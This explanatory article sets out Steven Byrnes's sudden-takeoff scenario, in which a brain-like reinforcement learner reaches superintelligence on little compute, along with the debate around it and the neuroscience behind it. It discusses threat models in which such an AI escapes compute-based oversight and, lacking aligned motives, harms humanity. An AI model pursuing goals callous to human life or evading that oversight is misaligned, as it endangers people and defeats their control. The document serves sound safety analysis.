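# Brain-like AGI on little computing power: the sudden-takeoff scenario

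## The scenario and the claims it is made of

In AI safety research, the sudden-takeoff scenario for brain-like AGI is a forecast of how artificial intelligence might come to exceed human ability. In this forecast, a small group of researchers works out the learning method of the human brain, or something close to it, writes it as a program, and finds that a few ordinary chips are enough to run it. The program is not developed from the chatbots and agents that companies sell today. It goes from a laboratory curiosity to being more intelligent than any person within two years at most, and possibly within a week. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies AI safety as a research fellow at Astera, set out the idea most fully in June 2025 in a pair of essays, *Foom & Doom 1* and *Foom & Doom 2*. "Foom" is slang for an explosive rise in capability, and "doom" refers to the human catastrophe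 that Byrnes expects to follow it.

### How companies build AI now

Byrnes contrasts his scenario with large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights, feed the network text and have it guess each next fragment. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the fragment that actually came next slightly more probable. This stage, called pretraining, covers a large part of what people have put online. The resulting network continues a proof, a recipe or an argument much as the people who write them would. Byrnes calls this process imitative learning and stresses how much it differs from human learning. Pretraining directly turns observing an output in some context into producing it there, whereas a person who hears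 a remark doesn't start repeating it unless something makes her want to.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the learner tries something, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the learner so that whatever earned a high reward becomes more likely. Nobody has to show it a right answer. Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go and, within 72-hour training runs, surpassed everything human players had worked out over centuries.

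Companies apply reinforcement learning to LLMs only after pretraining and a round of worked examples in following instructions. The reward may come from people's ratings of the answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* describes present models with an image that the AI researcher Yann LeCun introduced in 2016, treating pretraining as the cake, the worked examples as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. Reinforcement learning has since become a larger part of training. In 2026 Byrnes roughly guessed that reinforcement learning with automatic checks takes a fifth of the computation used to train an LLM. He had earlier guessed more than half, and he did not vouch for either number.

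Researchers measure that computing work, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition. A chip's speed is the number it performs per second, written FLOP/s. The research group Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, mostly in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A high-end AI chip manages around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, according to *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an engineer's critique of sudden takeoff. At that speed, training GPT-4 would have taken one chip some 630 years, or ten thousand chips about 23 days if they ran at full speed throughout. Compute governance, the regulation of AI through its chips, data centres and training runs, depends on training needing this much hardware, because few organisations can assemble it and outsiders may be able to find out which ones have.

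### General intelligence, superintelligence, takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The commentator Dean Ball thought that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met that definition or came close. Ajeya Cotra (2026) replied in the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence* that nobody has AGI yet. Helen Toner (2026) would prefer to retire the term, which she thinks stopped being useful in 2022, when ChatGPT turned out to be clearly both general and below human level at most things.

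For Byrnes, an AGI can work out and carry through almost any intellectual project that a person could, including ones nobody trained it for. His test case is an AI that writes a business plan, founds the company and builds it up to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He judges an AI by whether it can figure out things it doesn't already know how to do, rather than by how much it knows. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially all domains. He pictures a million sped-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann in telepathic contact. They might know nothing about cryptocurrency when first asked about it, but a day later they would understand it better than any expert.

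Takeoff is the transition from AI that has little effect on the world to superintelligence. A gradual takeoff lasts many years, during which governments and companies see increasingly capable systems in use and adapt to them. A sudden takeoff lasts weeks or months.

### The scenario as Byrnes tells it

The scenario begins with researchers who experiment with toy models and post their papers and code online. For years their work looks like a minor branch of the field. Byrnes compares it to probabilistic programming, which has a few benchmark wins, a few commercial uses and some enthusiasts, but which most people in AI ignore. Then somebody finds the right algorithm. He expects it to be a form of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, in which a learner builds its own predictive model of the world, proposes plans, and estimates how much reward each plan would bring. Human text is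 just one of the things it learns about.

Byrnes guesses that getting from the new system's first impressive results to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of work and zero to two calendar years. At the low end, a single training run produces both within the same week. He does not expect the developers to sell the system before then, or even to use it much themselves. The hardware is so cheap that they have no pressing need for revenue, and engineers who might build a product could improve the system instead. Superintelligence then arrives in a world much like the present one, but with better chips and better LLMs. He thinks this is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, but does not claim to know.

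### The brain in the basement

The scenario is older than LLMs. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a shared blog about whether a general AI could improve itself very fast. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of their debate at the trading firm Jane Street on 29 June 2011. At that debate Yudkowsky described the scenario that he and his colleagues tended to imagine as "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he said he had stolen from someone else. In this scenario, a small team, much like the hopeful AI projects of the day, finds some deep new insights, combines them with published ones, and works in a basement until it has an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The improved AI then reprograms itself again, and better, in a runaway cycle. The mathematician I. J. Good had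 called this an intelligence explosion, though recursive self-improvement is now a more common name.

Hanson compared this scenario to the story of Captain Nemo, who invents the submarine and much else on an island with a few helpers. Real innovation, he said, consists of many small steps spread over many people, and the first movers in farming and industry gained only a modest advantage over those who copied them. He granted that Yudkowsky might be right and that somebody should work on the possibility, but they disagreed about how probable it was. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson, 2011) records that the audience favored Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it, and adds that contrarians usually win such events.

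Byrnes keeps the small team, the modest hardware, the short interval and the unprepared world. He also keeps the expectation that the resulting AI would care nothing for human life unless somebody first makes a technical breakthrough.

Byrnes's scenario does not require recursive self-improvement. In Yudkowsky's version, the intelligence explosion starts when the AI becomes good at AI research. Byrnes argues that an AI with that skill would have it because it can figure out anything, and that by then the critical stage is over. He points out that eight billion people share basically one brain design, and that a person can take up industrial design without a new one. Self-improvement might still happen, and it would shorten the end of an already short period.

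The two men also differ over the brain as a model for AGI. Yudkowsky told the 2011 audience that the human brain was a "completely crap design" and that he hoped to build something quite unlike it. According to the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he imagined the first working prototype running on a two-gigahertz processor and doing small experiments to find out which of its mental processes worked better. Byrnes takes the brain as his model, including its flaws, and expects later improvements to come from size, speed and copying.

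### Five premises and two conclusions

Byrnes does not number his claims, but the argument comes apart into five.

1. A compact learning algorithm, far better than any in use, exists and nobody has found it yet. Byrnes speaks of a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and offers the human brain as proof that such a thing is possible.
2. The algorithm needs little compute. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousand times less compute than developers were using on LLMs in 2022. Measured against GPT-4 that is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or under eight months' work for a single chip of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. In practice he expects researchers to use ten or so such chips and to finish in a couple of weeks.
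3. LLMs do not reach superintelligence first.
4. Little work separates the new algorithm's first impressive result from superintelligence. Byrnes's figure of 30 person-years at most compares with the millions that he reads in *AI 2027*, a forecast that also ends in a sharp takeoff but gets there by way of LLMs.
5. A small group could do it with little warning to anyone else. Once the method is known, he thinks, the actors able to train a superintelligence from scratch would number in the tens of thousands, all over the world.

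In this scenario, compute governance is much less effective because there is no giant data centre to monitor. Researchers also have to work out how to align such a system, meaning how to give it motives that humans can live with, before it looks important, because there is no time afterwards.

The conclusion about governance depends on the first three premises and the part of the fifth that concerns small groups. Premise 3 matters because an LLM that reached superintelligence first would come out of a data centre that regulators could have watched. Premise 4 matters little, because even if the climb to superintelligence took a thousand researchers ten years, a rule about large training runs would still miss them, though governments would have longer to think of another rule.

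Premise 2 also has to hold for the first dangerous system, not just a more refined later version. Ryan Greenblatt raised this point in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. If he is right, regulators would have something to observe.

The conclusion about alignment rests on premises 1, 3 and 4 and on the lack of warning in premise 5. It could hold even if premise 2 is false. If the algorithm needed a ten-billion-dollar cluster but still went from unremarkable to superintelligent in three months, the alignment work would still have to be done in advance. Cheap hardware makes the problem worse because it removes the option of an enforced pause. The conclusion also depends on a sixth assumption, which Byrnes defends in *Foom & Doom 2*, that a system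 of this kind turns out callous unless its designers know how to prevent it. Someone who expects the system to be kind by default can accept all five premises without concluding that alignment work is urgent.

Moderate confidence in each premise leaves much less confidence in the whole scenario. Someone who gave each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it, would give all five together about 17 per cent. The premises do support one another, however. Byrnes's main reason for premise 4 is premise 1, because if intelligence has a simple core, a group that has the core has most of what it needs. Premise 3 is more separate, because the better algorithm could exist and need little computing power, yet still arrive too late to matter. Byrnes declined to argue for that premise in 2025. In the discussion under his July 2026 essay he still held it, again as an opinion he did not defend,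 writing that LLMs lack a certain human kind of figuring things out, "not now and not ever". By then language models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an open problem in geometry.

### Who believes it

Few people accept all five premises. Byrnes estimates that probably more than 95 per cent of those who work on AI alignment, safety and governance see LLMs as on a smooth, continuous path to superintelligence. He bases this on impressions rather than a survey. He lists organisations whose staff nearly all hold this view, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and reports that he once scrolled through 20 posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, before he found one that did not presuppose LLMs. The estimate covers safety specialists rather than AI researchers at large. It also concerns only the route through LLMs, so the share of these specialists who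 accept all five premises must be smaller than the remainder. Within the field, having once expected superintelligence to come from a small group now even counts against a person. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher and a long-standing opponent of Yudkowsky on takeoff, has called that expectation "improbable and crazy".

Parts of the chain have wider support. LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus both think that AGI will take something other than LLMs, and some people infer from this that AGI is too far off to worry about. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues against this inference using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a wait that has lasted *T* years has even odds of lasting *T* more. The usual formula for the chance of waiting at least another *t* years is *T*/(*T* + *t*). The transformer, the network design under LLMs, was nine years old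 when he wrote, so the chance that the next advance of that size comes within three years is 1 − 9/12, or a quarter. For an advance as large as deep learning, then sixteen years old, the chance reaches a quarter at about five years. This estimate is crude and depends on which past advances one counts. Still, it gives people who have no theory of the brain a reason to think a new method could come soon.

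Alexander agrees with Byrnes only up to that point. He expects the large companies to turn to a new method only if LLMs stall. They would then give it all the compute they already own and continue at the old pace from where LLMs stopped. He can therefore accept something like premise 1 and reject most of the rest.

Others examine the scenario because the consequences of being wrong about it would be severe. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* judges a fast takeoff "possible but unlikely" but still works through the hardware and training figures at length, because a system whose capabilities rose suddenly during training would leave humanity a single attempt at alignment and no failures to learn from. It cites the precedent of the Manhattan Project, where physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and did the calculation before they tested the bomb.

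## What a brain-like reinforcement learner is

The first two premises concern an algorithm that nobody has written yet, but Byrnes outlines it at length in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of fifteen posts that he was still revising in 2026. He uses "brain-like AGI" to mean a program that has similar algorithmic ingredients to the ones that give people general intelligence, and that can do the same kinds of intelligent things for the same underlying reasons. Programmers may take those ingredients from neuroscience or discover them independently, and they don't have to copy the brain faithfully. Byrnes gives the example of the Wright brothers, who drew extensively on large soaring birds but didn't copy their flapping.

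In *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, a talk to the research group EleutherAI, a listener asked Byrnes what "brain-like" meant. He replied that the most important thing is whether the system does model-based reinforcement learning, a term he uses loosely. A person who can predict that jumping in a lake will make her wet has a model. A child who burns a finger on the stove avoids the stove afterwards, which is reinforcement. The child also uses the model to avoid the stove, so the two work together. Byrnes concedes that the brain would probably not meet a textbook definition. In textbooks the reward depends on the state of the world and the action taken, but he argues that in the brain it also depends on what the animal is thinking.

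### The learning part and the steering part

Byrnes divides the regions of the brain by whether they are useful to the animal before they have learned anything. He calls those that start out useless the Learning Subsystem. It consists mainly of the cortex (the folded outer sheet of the brain), the striatum beneath it, and the cerebellum at the back. The thalamus, deep in the middle, works largely as part of the cortex. He estimates that the Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second post of the series, compares these regions to a new flash drive, which gives back nothing useful until somebody has written to it.

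The learning part has innate rules for changing its connections, an innate wiring plan and innate settings, such as how fast each area learns, but it starts without any content. Likewise, programmers fix the design of an artificial neural network, but its output is noise until it is trained. Over a lifetime the cortex builds a world model, a store of learned patterns that it uses to predict the next sensory input.

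The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and the genome fixes most of its circuits. It keeps a sleeping person breathing, raises goosebumps in the cold and contracts the right muscles in the right order for vomiting. It also supplies the reward. *Two subsystems*, the third post, uses this reward to explain why the cortexes of squirrels and humans each learn what their own species needs, although they run roughly similar algorithms. In Byrnes's explanation, which he admits is oversimplified, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn, while a human's rewards high social status. Ordinary software can have the same division. The chess program AlphaZero presumably contains a few lines of plain code that check for checkmate, and Byrnes counts those lines as its steering part.

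The two parts have trouble communicating, because the genome can't refer to anything the cortex has learned. For example, a mouse runs from a dark shape that expands overhead, since the shape is often a bird. The mouse's visual cortex may well learn to represent such shapes, but the genome can't specify which neurons will do so, because they differ from mouse to mouse. The escape circuit therefore uses a separate visual system in the brainstem, which is why Byrnes doesn't consider the brain's two sets of sensory equipment wasteful. It is harder to explain how a hardwired circuit could respond to a thought about debt or popularity, since it has no access to such concepts.

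A programmer has to choose what goes in the steering part, and Byrnes thinks some of its contents are necessary for intelligence. He expects a curiosity drive to be one of them, at least early in training, before the system has learned that seeking information is useful. Curiosity alone might lead it to look for patterns in clouds forever, so he suspects it also needs a push towards people, language and technology, much as newborns seem to have an innate pull towards faces and speech. Beyond that, the programmer can reward anything, so Byrnes does not expect human-like motives by default.

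### One decision, step by step

Byrnes's example is a person who is downstairs and feels cold.

1. The cortex settles on a thought: "I'll go upstairs and put on my sweater." Her senses and her world model limit what she can think. Someone at a desk in Boston can imagine scuba diving off Madagascar but can't think that she is doing it now. Within those limits, reinforcement learning has shaped which thoughts come up. Byrnes calls this component the Thought Generator, and it combines the world model with the actor, the part of a reinforcement learner that proposes actions.
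2. The striatum and some neighbouring areas grade the thought. They contain perhaps hundreds or thousands of small predictors, the Thought Assessors, each of which has learned to anticipate one signal in the steering part, such as a sweet taste, pain in the arm or a release of the stress hormone cortisol. One of them estimates how good the thought is overall. That predictor is the critic, and Byrnes calls its output the valence guess.
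3. The steering part receives this scorecard, along with direct signals from the body about hunger, pain and temperature, and produces the actual valence, a single number for how good the thought is. If it has no evidence of its own, it simply passes the guess through.
4. A high valence keeps the thought in place, and the thought starts to control her muscles, so she climbs the stairs. After a low valence the cortex drops the thought and produces another.
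5. She puts on the sweater. Its warmth reaches the brainstem, which now overrides the guess with a verdict based on what has actually happened. The gap between the verdict and the guess corrects the predictors.

The scorecard solves the communication problem by giving the hypothalamus a prediction it can use, such as "warmth is coming", instead of the cortical activity that represents the sweater, which it can't interpret. The scorecard also explains how the person weighs alternatives. According to Byrnes, she can't think about the gym and the café at once, because both thoughts use the same pools of neurons, so she has them one after the other and keeps the better one. Rats may do the same. In 2007 Johnson and Redish recorded from neurons in the hippocampus while rats paused at a fork in a maze, and found activity representing positions ahead of the rat, first along one path and then along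 the other.

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, his short summary of the project, Byrnes says he expects a "multi-dimensional value function", a scorecard with many entries rather than a single number. His main evidence is the "Dead Sea salt" experiment, in which rats learned that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water. The experimenters then used drugs to put the rats into a state of salt deprivation for the first time. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed to it, although they had never enjoyed that salt. A critic that had stored only that the lever was bad would have needed new experience to change. If the striatum instead predicts that salt is coming, the steering part can combine that prediction with the body's current need and overrule the bad grade at once.

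### How the estimate improves

Textbooks express the correction in step 5 as the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the critic's estimate, before a step, of the reward still to come, r is the reward during the step, and V(s′) is the estimate afterwards. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. If δ is positive, the outcome was better than the critic predicted. The critic then raises V(s) by a fraction of δ, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat its last action. This is called actor-critic learning.

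Suppose putting on the sweater gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, γ is 0.9, and the critic corrects half of each error. Both estimates start at zero.

| Trip | V downstairs, before | V at the wardrobe, before | δ on reaching the wardrobe | δ on putting on the sweater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 8.75 | 3.38 | 1.25 |
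| After many trips | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

On the first trip, the first surprise comes when the person puts on the sweater, and the error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10. By the second trip, reaching the wardrobe is already a pleasant surprise, with an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. With more trips, the surprise comes earlier, until she expects the whole reward as soon as she sets out. If someone has borrowed the sweater, the error at the wardrobe is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10.

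In this scheme, value moves back only one step per attempt. With steps of 0.3 seconds, a holiday planned a month ahead is roughly ten million steps away, so learning to plan it would seem to take about ten million attempts. Byrnes replies that the steps in a brain are not separate, because one idea can stay active across many of them. The idea "I'm getting my sweater" is active downstairs, on the stairs and at the moment of warmth, so the predictor can attach value to the idea itself, perhaps after a single trip.

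He also changes V from the textbook's discounted sum of all future rewards to something closer to the next verdict the steering part will give. The error is then r − V(s) when a verdict arrives, and V(s′) − V(s) the rest of the time. He supports this change from everyday experience, arguing that a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds doesn't seem twice as bad as one that hurts for twenty. In Go the choice makes no difference, because the only reward comes with the final result. Byrnes does not think much depends on the choice. He has only worked through his basic predictor circuit in his head and has not simulated it.

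### What MuZero and Dreamer already do

Parts of this design have worked in software for years. AlphaZero received the rules of chess and Go as code. Its successor MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019, had to learn what its moves do. MuZero contains three learned functions. The first converts the board or the screen into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third estimates the value of a hidden state and gives a probability for each move.

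MuZero plans by combining its three learned functions. It starts from the present position, follows a promising line of moves through the learned model, estimates the value of the position where the line stops, and uses the result to update its ratings of the moves that led there. It repeats this 800 times per move in board games and 50 times in Atari games, then favours the moves that the search explored most. Training adjusts all three functions together so that their predictions match the rewards and results that followed and the moves that the search favoured.

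Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learns a model that reconstructs what the agent sees and predicts rewards. An actor and a critic then train on sequences the model generates, typically fifteen steps long, so they need less play in the real game. The trained actor chooses its actions without searching. The third version collected diamonds in Minecraft, which requires a long chain of preparatory steps, without learning from any human examples.

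Both programs are actor-critic systems with a learned model, and both get their reward from outside the network. Byrnes notes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that MuZero will act at random forever if a programmer sets its reward to zero in all circumstances. Dreamer would still learn to predict its screen without reward, but it would have no basis for choosing one action over another. In this respect Dreamer is closer than MuZero to the cortex as Byrnes describes it, which learns to predict the senses whether or not there is a reward.

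A brain-like system would differ from MuZero and Dreamer in at least two ways. It would learn throughout its working life, whereas developers usually freeze a game-playing agent when training ends. Neuroscientists outside AI safety also want this. *Adaptive Intelligence* (Mathis, 2024) proposes drawing on animal behaviour to build agents that learn online and adapt rapidly when their surroundings change. A brain-like system's value estimate would also have many dimensions, as in the salt experiment, whereas MuZero and Dreamer each predict one overall quantity.

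The remaining difference is control over thinking. MuZero's programmers decided how many lines of play it would examine per move and wrote the formula that picks the next one, and each step in a line is one move in the game. In Byrnes's model, the system chooses its thoughts. It can call up a memory, restate the problem, or drop its approach and return to the problem later, and it learns from reward which of these habits work. A single thought can also cover a second or a month of events. Nobody has shown that adding these features to a Dreamer-like agent would produce general intelligence, and Byrnes avoids spelling out what he thinks is missing because he does not want to help anyone build it.

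### Where "brain-like" ends

Researchers use "brain-like" for very different things. Momennejad (2022) observes in *A Rubric for Human-like Agents and NeuroAI* that researchers in the cognitive, neural and computer sciences often use "human-like" and "neuroAI" inconsistently. Four other ideas are especially easy to confuse with brain-like AGI in Byrnes's sense.

Whole-brain emulation means scanning one person's brain and simulating it in enough detail to reproduce that person's mind. It would copy what the brain has learned, including memories and motives, and might succeed even if nobody understood how the brain learns. A brain-like AGI would instead start out untrained. Its programmers need the learning algorithm, but they can let training produce the rest, just as a student can train an image classifier with a hundred million parameters that nobody can explain.

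Spiking networks imitate the way neurons communicate, in brief pulses instead of continuous values. In a 2024 interview with The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Tony Zador recommends them mainly because they might save energy. A program doesn't need spikes to be brain-like in Byrnes's sense, and having them isn't enough, since a spiking network might only sort photographs. Neuromorphic chips have circuits that behave like neurons, but the scenario doesn't require them. In evolutionary search, a computer looks for programs by generating many variants, testing them and making new variants of the best ones. The search might find a brain-like learner or something entirely different.

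Byrnes doesn't see the lack of a body as a serious obstacle either. He mentions Christopher Nolan, an acclaimed Irish author and poet who had quadriplegia all his life, and adds that a programmer could supply a virtual body if one proved necessary. People can also do without some of the brain, since those born without a cerebellum can live independently and hold down a job.

A language-model agent that keeps notes between sessions and has gone through heavy reinforcement learning is harder to classify. It can predict the consequences of actions, so it has something like a world model, and reward has shaped it. Its written reasoning often contains a plan, a doubt about the plan and then a different plan, which looks a lot like choosing between the gym and the café. Byrnes once wrote that popular AI systems mostly or totally lack the ability to form thoughts that blend actions, predictions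 and flexible plans. He deleted the passage after a reader asked whether a language-model agent that plans by writing out its reasoning might qualify. He still believed something like it was true, but said it would take work to pin down.

Some reinforcement learning methods for LLMs train a critic alongside the model, but the finished agent typically runs without one, so no separate signal strengthens or cuts off a half-formed thought. The agent's notes also differ from continual learning, although the distinction is blurry. When a person hears a name and uses it a minute later, she may be relying on something closer to an LLM's use of the text in front of it than to any lasting change in her synapses. The difference is clearer over several months, because practice changes the network that does a person's thinking, while the agent's weights stay the same until the company trains it again.

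Byrnes judges a system by where its abilities come from, and he holds that LLMs owe theirs overwhelmingly to imitative learning. By that standard today's LLM agents are not brain-like reinforcement learners, however capable they are. But the definition does not exclude transformers. An agent with the same network design would qualify if it learned mainly from reward, ran a critic while it thought and updated its weights as it worked. AI companies could add those features one at a time. Brain-like AGI might then grow out of LLMs, in the same data centres, rather than arrive as a surprise from an obscure branch of the field.

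### How well neuroscience supports the picture

The best-established piece is the link between dopamine and the temporal-difference error. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. The neurons fired in bursts when the juice came unexpectedly. Once a light or sound reliably predicted the juice, they fired at the signal instead of at the juice. If the juice then didn't come, their firing dipped at the moment it was due. The error in the table above follows the same pattern. It starts at the sweater, moves towards the beginning of the trip and turns negative when the sweater is missing.

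Some dopamine neurons don't fit this account, because they burst when something unpleasant happens. Byrnes's explanation is that these neurons train predictors for reactions such as freezing or releasing cortisol, so a fright produces a positive error for the "freeze" predictor. The idea is plausible, but he does not claim to have proved it. He has also dropped some of his evidence on the diversity of dopamine signals, after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw persuaded him that one of the experiments had a different explanation.

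One argument that the cortex learns from scratch starts from its uniformity. The cortex handles vision, hearing, movement, language and planning with tissue that looks broadly alike everywhere, and its simpler three-layered areas shade gradually into the six-layered ones. Byrnes reasons that if one algorithm does all these jobs, learning must account for the differences, just as one network design can learn to produce text, images or music. The argument is weakest in its assumption of uniformity, because neuroscientists disagree about how uniform the cortex is, and one well-known map distinguishes 180 areas.

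Newborns offer a more direct test, because a cortex that starts from nothing can't be running their innate behaviour. Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex has no control over eye, face, head and limb movements at birth and acquires it slowly, over the first year and beyond. But evidence from infants is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate adults sticking out their tongues, and a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn.

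Byrnes also relies on the granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations for later layers to use. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion of them. The human genome holds under 8 billion bits, less than one bit for every six of these cells, so it can't list their connections individually. If the mixing is random at small scales, as Byrnes believes, whatever reads the result has to learn what it means. A compact rule might still produce orderly wiring, so the better evidence comes from fruit flies, where genetically identical animals have differently wired cells of this kind. Byrnes is not sure whether the same is true of vertebrates. Flies may also supply a counterexample. The discussion under *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor* mentions fly neurons that combine learned inputs with others that seem to bypass the random mixing, which might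 let a circuit work to some extent from the start and improve later.

Byrnes says it is hard to tell how many neuroscientists agree with him, since few ask which parts of the brain learn from scratch. When he asked a veteran of the field for an up-to-date reference, he was pointed to a book from 25 years earlier. He counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as an ally. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* also calls his two-part account "a remarkable synthesis". Its author had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific cost functions, or scoring rules for learning, to train different areas of the cortex. Byrnes lists as opponents evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules, and others who describe the newborn cortex as already "pretrained" by evolution.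 Zador also looks to evolution and development to explain how animals learn from so little data.

This dispute matters for the whole scenario because, if a newborn cortex already contains a lot of useful content, someone who finds the brain's learning rule will still lack much of what makes the brain intelligent. Replacing what is missing might take a long search like evolution's, or a lot of computing. Premise 1, the compact algorithm, would then be in doubt even if Byrnes were right about dopamine and the steering part.

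Other researchers question the reinforcement-learning half. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, a computational model from 2014, treats choosing a goal and pursuing it as separate phases with substantially different values. In this model, the brain reasons backwards from the goal because projecting every possible action forwards would be harder to compute. Byrnes's model could accommodate the backward reasoning, since a critic can also grade the thought "to get there I would first need this". The change of values between phases would complicate his scorecard. Amitai Shenhav, who studies decision-making, goes further in Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis* (2026). He says that his field's models work well on constrained laboratory tasks but face fundamental obstacles with ordinary behaviour, such as adjusting the radio and talking to a child while driving. He suspects that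 the brain may not represent goals explicitly, and that "RL is probably over".

If Shenhav is right, model-based reinforcement learning might still lead to AGI, but the human brain would no longer be proof that it can.

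## Whether a much better learning algorithm remains to be found

Byrnes could be wrong about parts of the neuroscience and still be right that the brain runs a far better learning algorithm than any that programmers have. In *Foom & Doom 1* he calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". People went to the moon without a smarter being assigning the tasks and keeping the project on course, so some algorithm can do such things. Byrnes expects that LLMs never will, and infers that they are the wrong kind of algorithm.

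Byrnes's case that the right kind of algorithm is also simple starts with the size of the genome. The genome holds about 750 megabytes, while the adult brain has about 150 trillion connections between neurons. As with the cerebellum's granule cells, the genome is too small to list these connections, so it must mostly contain rules for growing and learning. This argument applies to the whole brain, so Byrnes offers it to readers who reject his view that the cortex starts out blank. But it limits only the algorithm's length, and a 750-megabyte program can be extremely complicated. By comparison, the core code for training an LLM takes a few hundred lines. One commenter under the essay wrote that people may need a long time to reverse-engineer even a short genetic recipe.

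The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split some six or seven million years ago, which left evolution little time to invent new machinery. Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, gives figures consistent with this in *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022). In most mammals, a bigger brain needs bigger neurons and proportionately more supporting cells, so the gains from size diminish. Primate brains don't have this problem, and the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size. If people are clever mainly because they have more of the same tissue, a programmer who had the ape's algorithm might get the human one just by making it larger. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce an ape, and finding the ape's algorithm may be the hard part.

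The human brain did not change when people took up farming, physics or rocketry, none of which has an obvious connection with life on the savannah. But the same brain went without farming or writing for most of its history, so accumulated culture explains part of these achievements. To show what brains can do without being taught, Byrnes cites Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children invented among themselves with no grammatical language to copy. An LLM trained without any grammatical sentences would not start producing them. But linguists who believe that grammar is innate cite the same children as evidence. The children were clearly born with something that helped, which could have been a better way of learning or knowledge that had already evolved.

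### Why nobody has found it

The most common objection, which Byrnes associates with Paul Christiano, is that AI is so valuable that somebody would have found a much better method by now if one existed. Byrnes concedes that technologies with great profit potential rarely make sudden leaps that could have come years earlier. He lists some exceptions: wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

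The suitcase and the bat don't support Byrnes's argument much, because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year to improve them. The chain reaction is a closer parallel. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group split uranium atoms without realising it, but nobody recognised fission until four years later. A working reactor followed in 1942. Byrnes argues that missing knowledge in physics held up everything that depended on it, and that missing knowledge about learning could be holding up AI in the same way.

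In 2025 he also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dated from 1859 and carried a million-dollar prize. He argued that the long wait for a proof did not mean that none existed, or that it had to be enormous. A proof was found in November 2026 with the help of AI, which fits the view that LLMs will find the next learning algorithm themselves.

Byrnes's strongest evidence that something is still missing is the state of neuroscience. Researchers have dozens of contradictory theories about what the six or so layers of the cortex do. A correct and complete theory could be turned into a simulation that sees, talks and reasons, whereas the existing simulations are toys with no practical use. But a commenter argued that neuroscience is an old field whose researchers have not found the brain's core algorithm, if it has one, so there is little reason to expect them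 to find it within ten years.

### Whether deep learning has already found it

Another commenter thinks the search is largely over, and quotes Millidge's statement that machine-learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Researchers have built several rivals to the transformer, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, which match it but do not clearly beat it. The commenter argues that if such different designs perform equally well, most of the gains must come from scale. On this view, people dismiss deep learning as a hack because they expected the answer to come from somewhere else.

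A third reader replied that these networks may share a limit because they all learn in the same way, by adjusting weights until they predict text well. Their similar performance is therefore weak evidence about a learner that works differently.

Millidge's own figures only partly support the objection. He estimated that the cortex has 16 billion neurons with about a thousand connections each, with 400 to 700 billion of those connections in the language areas. PaLM, a large Google language model of the time, had 540 billion parameters, and he judged that the language models of 2022 roughly matched people, to within a factor of ten or so. Brains and artificial networks therefore seemed to follow much the same curve relating size to performance.

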